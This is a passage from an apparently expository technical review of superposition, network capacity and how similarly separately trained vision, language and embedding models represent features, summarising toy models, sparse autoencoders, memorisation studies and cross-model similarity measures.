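The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I, and let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. A network that drops the second feature can only guess its mean, which costs I(p/3 − p²/4). A network that stores both in opposite directions has h = x₁ − x₂. With zero biases, it makes no error when only one feature is active. When both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the average square of that is 1/6. Sharing therefore costs p²(1 + I)/6. For I up to 1, it beats dropping the second feature when

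p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

Two equally important features should share a single unit if each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%, and above it the network should drop the second. If the second is ten times as important, the threshold is again 16%, but above it the network should drop the first. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity and found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them.

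### Dividing dimensions among features

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat these outcomes as a budgeting problem. They define the capacity that a network gives to feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. This counts capacity in hidden dimensions. A feature with a direction to itself has capacity 1, a member of an opposite pair ½, a corner of a regular pentagon ⅖, and a dropped feature 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions.

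Assume that extra capacity never hurts, so the network uses all it has. Let gᵢ be the drop in loss per unit of capacity added to feature i. If two partly represented features had different gains, moving a small amount of capacity ε from the one with the lower gain to the one with the higher gain would reduce the loss by ε times the difference. At the optimum no such move helps, so all partly represented features have the same gain, λ. A dropped feature has no capacity to give up, so it stays dropped as long as its gain at zero capacity is no more than λ. A feature with a full dimension can't take any more, and it keeps that dimension as long as its gain there is at least λ.

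Sharing a dimension also requires diminishing returns from giving any one feature more of it. If returns increased instead, a feature that gained a slightly larger share would end up with the whole dimension.

Scherlis and colleagues solved a case in which the network must output Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sparsity enters through k, the average of x⁴. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise takes one of two values, +a or −a, k is 1 divided by the probability that it is active. With k = 5, so that such a feature is active a fifth of the time, their loss gives

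gᵢ = 8vᵢ² / (1 + Cᵢ)².

In a network with two dimensions and four features of importance 10, 4, 3 and 1, the first feature gets a dimension to itself, because it still gains 200 per unit at full capacity and no other feature can gain more than 128. The second and third share the other dimension so that their gains are equal, which means 4/(1 + C₂) = 3/(1 + C₃). This gives C₂ = 5/7 and C₃ = 2/7, with a gain of about 44 each. The fourth would gain at most 8, so it gets no capacity.

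| Importance of feature | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, k = 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two dimensions, k = 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Two dimensions, k below 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three dimensions, k = 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Water-filling with 2 bits | 1.18 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0 |

The last row shows how the water-filling rule would allocate bits if the importances were variances. This rule also equalises marginal gains and leaves out the least important feature. But there is no limit to how many bits a feature can use, so the most important feature keeps receiving more, whereas no feature can use more than one dimension. Extra bits also always bring diminishing returns, while extra dimensions do so here only when k is above 3.

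This difference affects how far separate runs should agree. If the middle two features were equally important, every optimal network with k = 5 would give each of them half a dimension. With k below 3, it would have to drop one, and nothing in the task would determine which. Superposition can therefore make optimal networks more alike in which features they keep, because features of nearly equal importance share capacity instead of one being dropped arbitrarily. This may not hold for trained networks, since Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving between geometries and often stops at a worse one.

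### The same features in a different order

Superposition also adds a new way for networks to differ. Suppose two networks each store the same five features, equally important and independent, as a regular pentagon. The first arranges them around the pentagon in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Both networks have the same loss, but CKA and CCA between them are both 0, because every weighted sum of the first network's units is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the second's. CKA between any two such pentagons equals the fraction of neighbouring pairs they share, which averages 0.5 for a random order.

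In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA on a large test set depends only on each network's table of inner products between feature directions. When two networks store the same n features in m units along unrelated random directions, their CKA score is about m/n for m much smaller than n. Two such networks with 1,000 features and 100 units would score about 0.1.

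The features are often still recoverable. According to compressed sensing theory, if only s of n features are active at a time, a number of random measurements proportional to s·ln(n/s) is enough to recover them exactly. For 10 active features out of 1,000, s·ln(n/s) is about 46. Two networks can therefore score low even when they represent the same features. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs with identical features were more heavily compressed.

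Because random directions are the worst case, Liu and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to compress and recover the same sparse features. One network's raw activity still predicted the other's less well as they reduced the number of units, but prediction from the recovered features stayed almost perfect until there were too few units to recover the features.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared what the two networks had stored. The networks had 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons. Each feature was active 10% of the time, and importance fell ninefold from the first feature to the last. Pairs with more neurons had more stored features in common, and with 32 neurons both networks stored nearly all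 64. But the two networks distributed their common features differently across their neurons. Almost every neuron's mix of features correlated at less than 0.5 with that of its best match in the other network.

Longon and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, with ideally one number per feature. Matching these numbers across the two networks instead of matching neurons raised the score sharply at 16 and 32 neurons. At 8 neurons it lowered the score, and they suspect that the two networks had too few features in common. If so, the networks with the tightest bottleneck differed in which features they represented as well as in how they arranged them. Each feature was only 2% to 6% more important than the next, which helps explain this difference because there was no clear cut-off between features to keep and features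 to drop.

Results from full-sized networks are less clear. With two ImageNet-trained copies of a vision transformer, sparse autoencoders raised the matching score at both layers tested. With two such copies of a ResNet, they raised it at a deep layer but lowered it at an intermediate one. Liu and colleagues compared two pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs and layers, one model's sparse features predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. However, they trained the two models' autoencoders jointly and rewarded each for a code that could reconstruct the other model's activity, so part of the gain may have come from the training method.

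These results bear on the finding that wider image networks score as more similar to each other. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their features less, so superposition distorts their similarity scores less and the scores rise even if the shared content doesn't. If so, narrow networks may be more alike than their CKA scores indicate. But in Longon and colleagues' toy networks the shared content grew too, so reduced distortion can't be the whole explanation.

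The data may also limit how freely networks arrange their features. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks put features that tend to occur together in perpendicular directions, or side by side if there is no room for that. The networks put features that rarely occur together in opposite directions. Many real features are correlated in these ways, so two networks trained on similar data may arrange their features more similarly than two toy networks that form pentagons from independent features.

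### From stored examples to features

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on unlimited fresh data, so the networks could not memorise examples. In another Anthropic study, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. The data had 10,000 equally important features, each active one time in a thousand, and in most experiments the network had only two hidden units. They rescaled every example to length 1, which makes memorising easier, and trained for 50,000 steps on the full dataset.

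For each value of T, they plotted how much of a dimension the network gave to each feature, using a measure equivalent to the capacity formula above. They plotted the same quantity for each training example, using its hidden vector in place of the feature's direction. They also plotted the error on new inputs and the two-dimensional vectors themselves.

With a small number of examples, T, the feature directions formed a messy scatter, but the examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides, and each example took up 2/T of a dimension. The network represented each example as if it were a feature. This works because the network receives only one example at a time, and two examples rarely share any active features, since each has only about ten out of 10,000. With unlimited numerical precision, a network of this kind could memorise any number of perpendicular examples in two units.

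With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, from around 700 examples to around 5,000, neither pattern was clear, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell, which is known as double descent. In a replication published with the paper, the independent researcher Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but with boundaries at about 100 and 20,000 examples. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain why the boundaries differed. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, replicated most of the findings with a tenth as many features.

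On the compression account, a network switches to storing features when it no longer has room for every example. Jermyn tested this by increasing the weight decay, which should make it harder to hold many examples and so bring the switch forward, but the switch didn't move. Instead, across different sparsities, networks switched once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data. That suggests a network learns features when they recur often enough for it to tell them apart, whether or not it has run out of room. The evidence is limited, since weight decay is only one way to restrict capacity and the pattern was less tidy in networks with more hidden units.

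This is the most direct toy comparison of interpolation with imperfect fit, but Henighan and colleagues didn't compare representations between runs. At each size, they trained four networks on different samples and averaged their errors. The geometry implies that two networks can memorise the same 100 examples, and so hold the same content, yet have an average CKA of only about 0.02 if the order of the examples round the polygon is random. Networks that memorise different samples also differ in content.

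Networks that store features could store the same ones, because features belong to the source of the data and not to one sample. But each network stores only five, and if each chose at random from 10,000 equally important features, two networks would share 0.0025 features on average. As with the autoencoder that had two equal variances, the sample might determine which features are stored. In 20,000 examples, some features will by chance appear 30 times and others 10, and Elhage and colleagues found that more frequent features take up more space. Two networks trained on different samples could then favour different features, even though both fit imperfectly.

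Jermyn also trained a network on 30,000 examples in which one example appeared five times. The network stored that example and four of the five ordinary features. A network can therefore store quirks of its dataset in the same layer as features of the world, and storing one leaves less room for the other.

### Neurons with one main job

Several studies from 2026 found that most neurons in large models do not respond to unrelated things. Most should if these models packed unrelated features together as the toys do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and roughly another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata notes that the figures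 depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation can be and still count.

Two further studies support the general picture by different methods. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have a single function or one that far outweighs the others, though some mix unrelated functions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to both a question about a password cracker and one about a Gospel, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

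These findings count against the idea that neurons are arbitrary bundles of features, but they don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. They concern neurons in layers where an activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with units. The hidden layer in Elhage and colleagues' toy model has no such function and corresponds more closely to the residual stream, the vector that carries information between a language model's layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to that stream. A large model has over a million neurons but a stream of only a few thousand dimensions, so those vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron represents a single feature.

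A model can use many neurons at a time even if each neuron has only one job. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers and raised its loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models therefore spread each prediction over more neurons, so two models could more easily divide the same work differently.

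Cammarata's account of limited capacity is the most directly relevant to compression. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for particular cars. Similarly, when two features usually occur together and there is room for only one, Elhage and colleagues' toy network can store their combination and drop the difference between them. But Elhage and colleagues' main experiments used independent features, which have nothing in common to merge.

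If real networks mostly merge related features, limited capacity should lead different networks to the same broad concepts, much as languages with few colour words have broad colour terms. That would support the compression account better than the toy networks with independent features do. It would also mean that a network has no fixed list of features, because "car" could be one feature in a network of one size and a merger of several in a network of another. Still, these studies describe neurons within individual models, and a neuron with one clear function in one model may have no counterpart in another. Cammarata describes neurons that grow offshoots during training, such as one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Comparing separately trained models would show whether another run grows the same offshoots.

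## Language models of different sizes trained on similar text

A large image classifier can memorise every label in its training set. Large language models are a better test of the compression account if they can't memorise all their training text, because each then has to leave something out. Whether a model can memorise its text depends on how many bits it can store and how many the text contains.

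### How many bits a model can memorise

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity by training models on text without any patterns. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. Nothing in such a sequence helps a model to predict the next token, so it can beat chance only by having memorised something about that sequence. For a set of n sequences, the number of memorised bits is

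704n − Σ log₂(1/p(s)),

where p(s) is the probability that the trained model gives to sequence s. The sum is the length of the whole set after compression with the model's help.

Researchers trained GPT-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on increasingly large datasets. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits rose to a maximum of about 3.6 per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

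*Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives a different estimate of 2 bits per parameter, for invented facts that each appear 1,000 times in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits from a test modelled on the one by Morris and colleagues, so the figure depends heavily on the architecture and training.

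### Whether the training text fits

The smallest model in Meta's original Llama 3 release has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can memorise 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If an average token carries just one bit that a reader with a perfect knowledge of language couldn't predict, which is a cautious assumption, the training text holds about 520 times as much information as the model can memorise. At 2 bits per parameter, the ratio is about 940. Even if the model could use all 32 bits of every parameter for storage, the ratio would be about 59.

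So this model is far too small to interpolate its training text, whichever estimate of bits per parameter is right. The image classifiers described earlier had more than enough capacity to memorize their shuffled labels, which would all fit in a model with only 46,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from the web. As the training set grew, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Beyond that point they retained less about particular passages and began to predict new text better. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model that can't store each passage separately has to share information among them, and so learns what they have in common. This is the compression account applied to a single model. The timing of the change is consistent with the theory, but in Jermyn's toy networks a similar switch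 seemed to depend on how often features recurred rather than on how hard examples were to store.

### Unpredictable text and missing patterns

A language model's remaining error has more than one source. No knowledge of English helps to predict the digits after "the winning ticket was number", so a model can get them right only by memorising that sentence. Other errors come from patterns that the model could have learned but didn't. Researchers separate the two with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the losses of many training runs. A common form is

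L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the part of the loss on new text that no model can remove, because the text itself is unpredictable. The second term is the cost of limited size and the third the cost of limited data.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) take α to be about 0.46 in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. With that value, a model with ten times as many parameters has a second term about 65% smaller and the same L₀.

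The second term matters most for shared representations. Two models are alike in an interesting way if they miss the same learnable patterns, but not if they merely both fail to memorise lottery numbers. Huang and colleagues argue from the scaling law that a large enough model learns some things that a small one would miss even with unlimited data. They tested this by experiment because the argument extends the fitted curves to infinite data, where the curves may not hold.

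### The tasks that small models miss

Researchers trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of text. They mixed two invented tasks into this text. Both tasks use 100 ordinary tokens that the researchers had assigned hidden values from 0 to 99, one each.

In the comparison task, a third token indicates whether the first has a lower value than the second. For example, "resort zebrafish pony" means that "resort" has a lower value than "zebrafish". In the modular addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two tokens' values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The researchers held back half for testing and varied the frequency of the rest from about 1,000 in every batch of training text to one in every ten batches.

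The small models did not learn the rarer tasks. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies, and they answered correctly on pairs they had never seen, so they had learned the hidden order and weren't just reciting examples. Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models with more frequent examples moved from memorising to generalising. Within a single training run, the models learned tasks in order of frequency. The same was true of two related tasks that occur naturally in Dolma, one of which is to continue "it has increased from 20 to" with a larger number.

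Huang and colleagues then looked for the features behind these answers. In a model that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer encoded the order of all 100 tokens. When the researchers replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as predicted 96% of the time. For modular addition, the features were periodic waves, which in effect place the numbers around circles so that 99 comes next to 0. Larger models and models that saw the task more often acquired both kinds of feature faster.

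The smallest model had enough capacity to store an ordering of 100 tokens, which takes about 525 bits. The "4 million" model has nearly 7 million parameters, enough for about 25 million bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. It failed because the task had to compete with everything else in Dolma.

### Learning a rare task and losing it again

Huang and colleagues attribute the competition to interference between training updates. An example of a rare task changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary text. A small model has yet to learn much of what is common in ordinary text, so that text keeps causing large updates to the same weights, which undo the change before the next rare example arrives. A large model has already fitted the common patterns well, so ordinary text changes those weights little, and the model retains what it learned from one rare example until the next.

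Two measurements support this. The first kept the total number of examples constant but gave the model up to 100 of them every 100 batches instead of one in every batch. The model learned the task less well when the gaps between bunches were large. The second looked at the weights of the neurons most involved in the comparison task, and compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed them with the direction that would improve the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine between the two directions was 0.10 ± 0.09 and swung widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model it was practically zero, ± 0.02, so ordinary text hardly disturbed the task.

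They also solved a linear version, in which one hidden layer of N units serves several tasks. The best hidden layer keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength within the task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The utilities of the common task's features are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with four units therefore uses all of them for the common task, and it needs a fifth to keep a feature of the rare task. If a narrower network briefly learns the rare task's feature, a feature of the common task later replaces it.

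Rate-distortion theory predicts this order, with bits going first to frequent and useful distinctions. The order implies that two networks of equal width trained on the same data should keep the same features, and that a wider network should keep those and add more. The OLMo experiment supports the order but doesn't test whether separately trained models agree, because Huang and colleagues compared models of different sizes rather than several runs of one size. They also tested only two injected tasks, and in the OLMo models they varied frequency but not complexity.

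### When several features do the same job

The linear version assumes that no two tasks share features, so no feature can substitute for another. Real data are more redundant. A model may be able to recognise a bird from its beak, its feathers or the water behind it, and once it relies on one of these, the others do little to reduce its error.

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that networks in this situation learn only some of the useful features, and that which ones they learn depends partly on chance. Their evidence comes from images and genomics, not language. In one experiment they discuss, Zhang and Bottou trained four copies of an image network on ImageNet from different random seeds and joined their representations. They then compared the result with a single network of the same total size on new image datasets, retraining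 only the final classifier in each case.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard network | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One network four times as large | 77.6 | 37.3 | 72.7 |
| Four standard networks joined | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |

On ImageNet, joining four networks was hardly better than enlarging one, but on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the joined networks gained nine points. The four copies must have learned different features that were equally good for ImageNet but not for other tasks, even though they all had limited capacity and the same data. The autoencoder with two equal variances behaved the same way. The single large network didn't learn the missing features either, so extra parameters alone don't remove this kind of idiosyncrasy.

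Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new data, may not bring the lost features back. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which each image combined a CIFAR picture with a handwritten digit that matched the label 99% of the time. Researchers trained a network on these images, then retrained its last layer on data in which the digits no longer predicted the label. Its accuracy reached 81%, compared with 90% for a network trained on the second dataset from the start. Training with the predictive digits had kept the first network from learning some of what it could have learned from the pictures.

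Yang and colleagues extend the argument to fine-tuning that adjusts all the weights. If the weights stay close to their starting values, fine-tuning mostly recombines features the network already has. With longer training on plenty of new data, the weights may move further, and Huang and colleagues assume that post-training can teach small models the tasks they missed. The question for language models is therefore how much data and training they need to learn a lost feature, which neither group measured.

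### Matching neurons

A direct way to compare two language models is to look for neurons that respond to the same text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. To estimate how much correlation to expect by chance, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlations, averaged across the other models, exceeded the chance level by more than 0.5.

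Only 4.16% of neurons passed in GPT-2 small and 1.23% in the larger GPT-2 medium. Size may not explain the difference, because the figure was also low, at 1.26%, in Pythia-160M, which is close in size to GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small may be an exception.

The neurons that matched were easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter and to tokens beginning with it, and such neurons existed for eighteen letters. Others responded to medical text, to places in Canada, or when the previous token was a comma. Universal neurons were inactive on most text and had large weights. Weight decay shrinks weights during training, so a neuron that keeps large ones is probably important to the model.

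This low match rate is consistent with the evidence that most neurons in large models have one main function, since another model may divide that function among several neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) says that neurons are also hard to compare directly because many respond to several things. It cites work that found closer agreement between models after extracting sparse features.

### Matching sparse features

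Sparse autoencoders, which Longon and colleagues applied to toy networks, extract the features. The encoder turns the activity h of one layer into a list of numbers, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ sets most entries to zero. In the common TopK version, σ keeps only the k largest numbers. The decoder then rebuilds the activity as W_dec z + b_dec. Each entry in z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the layer.

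Researchers comparing features between models need to know how often the same features recur in two autoencoders trained on a single model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of them. If two different models share 30% of their features by such a measure, the mismatch may come from the autoencoders and not from differences between the models.

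The recurrence rate varies with the set-up and with how often a feature is active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if the cosine between its direction and that of some feature there was at least 0.7. This practically never happens by chance, since cosines between random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically differ from zero by only about 0.04. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features recurred in either nearly all of them or almost none.

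Features that nearly always recurred were active on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never did. Removing the frequent, stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings, while unstable features more often responded to fragments of words.

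The compression account predicts this dependence on frequency, but here the autoencoders all describe the same model. The unstable features' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the layer, so they weren't just noise. Similarly, the linear autoencoders described earlier learned the same plane but different axes within it.

### One dictionary for several models

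When separately trained autoencoders don't match, the difference may come from the models, the autoencoders, or both. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoid differences between autoencoders by learning one list of features, or dictionary, for four models at once. The models are versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature, such as number 500, is meant to represent the same thing in all four. Because the models split text into different tokens, the researchers compare their activity at points where all four have read the same text.

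When each model chose its own features from the shared dictionary, those features explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activity. Separate dictionaries explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much. A shared feature's activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of the best-matched features from separate autoencoders. All four models used most of the features about equally often.

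Features from one model could also be used to reconstruct another's activity. Qwen3's features explained 78.2% of the variance in Gemma 3's activity, compared with 82.5% for Gemma 3's own. However, the features in that test were chosen using all four models, and training also rewarded the autoencoder for this kind of agreement. The shared dictionary may therefore overstate how alike the models are, while matching separate dictionaries understates it.

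A fairer test uses a model that played no part in building the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for each added model. The results came close to those of a dedicated autoencoder. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a dictionary built from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. That dictionary left 13.2% to 14.5% of the variance unexplained in those four models and 10.6% in OLMo, which was added later. The paper also compares the inputs that most strongly activated each of 590 candidate features in different models. The median overlap, meaning the share of all listed inputs that appeared in both models' lists, was 0.569. If the lists are equally long, about 73% of one model's top inputs are also in the other's. Two unrelated features would share almost no top inputs. However, the 590 candidates are less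 than 2% of the dictionary's 32,768 features and may not be typical.

These results suggest that current models of moderate size share many features. They don't show that limited capacity is the cause, because the models also learned from similar text and are all transformers. They also don't show whether models of very different sizes share as many features. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that AI companies release small versions of their largest models, cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that the vectors representing single tokens have nearly the same geometry in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, with correlations above 0.9. Those vectors come before and after all the layers that combine words in context, so their similarity is little evidence about the layers between.

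### The same answer by different routes

Models with similar features may still use them differently. Sun and Toneva tested this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), using sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Tom". They made variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task. They then checked whether a measure of representational similarity could tell a model's variants from a different model. Their score is close to 1 if the measure can't tell them apart, which suggests that both models use the same algorithm, and close to 0 if it always can.

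One study compared models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a single task. The average similarity between models was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 across families. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B seem to solve the task in the same way despite a seventeenfold difference in size, which agrees with earlier studies that worked out the algorithms by hand. On this task, a model's family mattered much more than its size. The two families differ in both training text and design, so we can't tell from this result which is responsible.

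### Translating between embedding spaces

Some language models turn a whole passage of text into a single vector, called an embedding, which search engines use to find passages with similar meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any passage embedded by both models. This is possible only if the two sets of embeddings have similar and sufficiently distinctive shapes.

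Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, maps both models' embeddings into a common space and back out. Training rewards it for producing vectors that a second network can't distinguish from genuine ones. It also rewards returning each vector to where it started after a round trip through the other model's space, and preserving the distances between passages. They used a million passages from each model, with no passages in common, and kept the best of several training runs because the method is unstable.

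To score a translation, they ranked 8,192 genuine embeddings by closeness to it. Random guessing would put the right one first about once in 8,000 attempts and give it an average rank of 4,096. Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, were all built from BERT. Between these, the right passage already ranked first at least 99% of the time without translation, so only pairs with different origins are informative. The table gives the range over those pairs, with a separate row for CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text.

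| Test material | Right passage first | Average rank | Rank by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-based questions and answers | 82–100% | 1.0–2.9 | 4,096 |
| Tweets | 53–100% | 1.0–13 | 400 |
| Medical records | 1–60% | 18–1,414 | 4,096 |
| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP | 0–72% | 4–3,233 | 4,096 |

For ordinary text, this is the strongest evidence that separately trained language models share geometry, because the method had no information about which vectors belonged together. The method also needed a lot of data. For one pair of models, reducing one model's share of the training passages from a million to 50,000 lowered the success rate from 92% to 81%, and reducing it to 10,000 lowered the rate to 1%.

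The average cosine between a translation and its target ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for these pairs, but this is weak evidence that the translations were accurate. A simpler method that almost never found the right passage still reached 0.67 to 0.85, because many embeddings in one model point in roughly the same direction. The experiment also provides little evidence about capacity, because the main text models all had between 109 million and 278 million parameters and were trained for much the same purpose.

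The weak results on medical records are partly due to vec2vec itself, which had trained only on the Wikipedia-based text. They could also mean that models represent specialised subjects less similarly, as the compression account would predict for rare distinctions. Jha and colleagues also tried to identify the diseases in a record by comparing its embedding with embeddings of disease names. With GTE's embeddings of the records and Stella's embeddings of the names, one of the ten closest names was correct for 83% of records before translation and 68% after it. The two models had represented those diseases alike, and the translation lost some of that similarity.

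## Vision, language and chemistry models compared with one another

Embedding models trained on web text may form similar representations because they share that text. Comparing a model trained only on images with one trained only on words weakens this explanation, since their training data have no common form. The two models can't take the same input, so researchers use captioned pictures. They give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then check whether pictures that lie close together in the vision model have captions that lie close together in the language model.

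### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. They grouped the models by how well each transferred to a varied set of visual tasks, then measured nearest-neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. The most capable models represented the photographs in similar ways, while the weak ones differed more from one another.

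They next compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. More capable vision models also agreed more with language models. CLIP, which was trained on images and text together, agreed most with language models, but it agreed less after further training on image classification. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

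The best overlap was about 0.16, so a picture and its caption had, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours in common. Chance would give 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with large differences still to explain.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose the world is a series of events, and a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the inner product of its representations of a and b becomes

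⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. If two events occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is 2.08. When every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, that number is the same for the pictures and the captions, so both models learn the same table of inner products. Huh and colleagues illustrate this with colour. Statistics of which colours occur together in photographs and in text both produce a layout of colours roughly like that of human perception.

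The derivation assumes that a representation can reproduce the whole table exactly, so limited capacity plays no part in it. It also assumes that pictures and captions match perfectly, which real ones don't. Huh and colleagues note that a picture can't convey a belief in free speech. They suggest that when inputs carry too little information or models have too little capacity, the poorer representation can align with the richer one only up to a limit set by what the two inputs have in common and by each model's capacity.

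This suggestion explains why a small model might differ from a large one, but not how two small models compare. Two models that share very little information can still have a similarity score of 1, for example if both keep only the difference between animals and vehicles.

In a preliminary test of the role of information, Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten long, detailed picture captions. Agreement between vision and language models was higher with the more detailed captions. The models stayed the same, so their capacity can't explain the difference.

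### Correcting for chance

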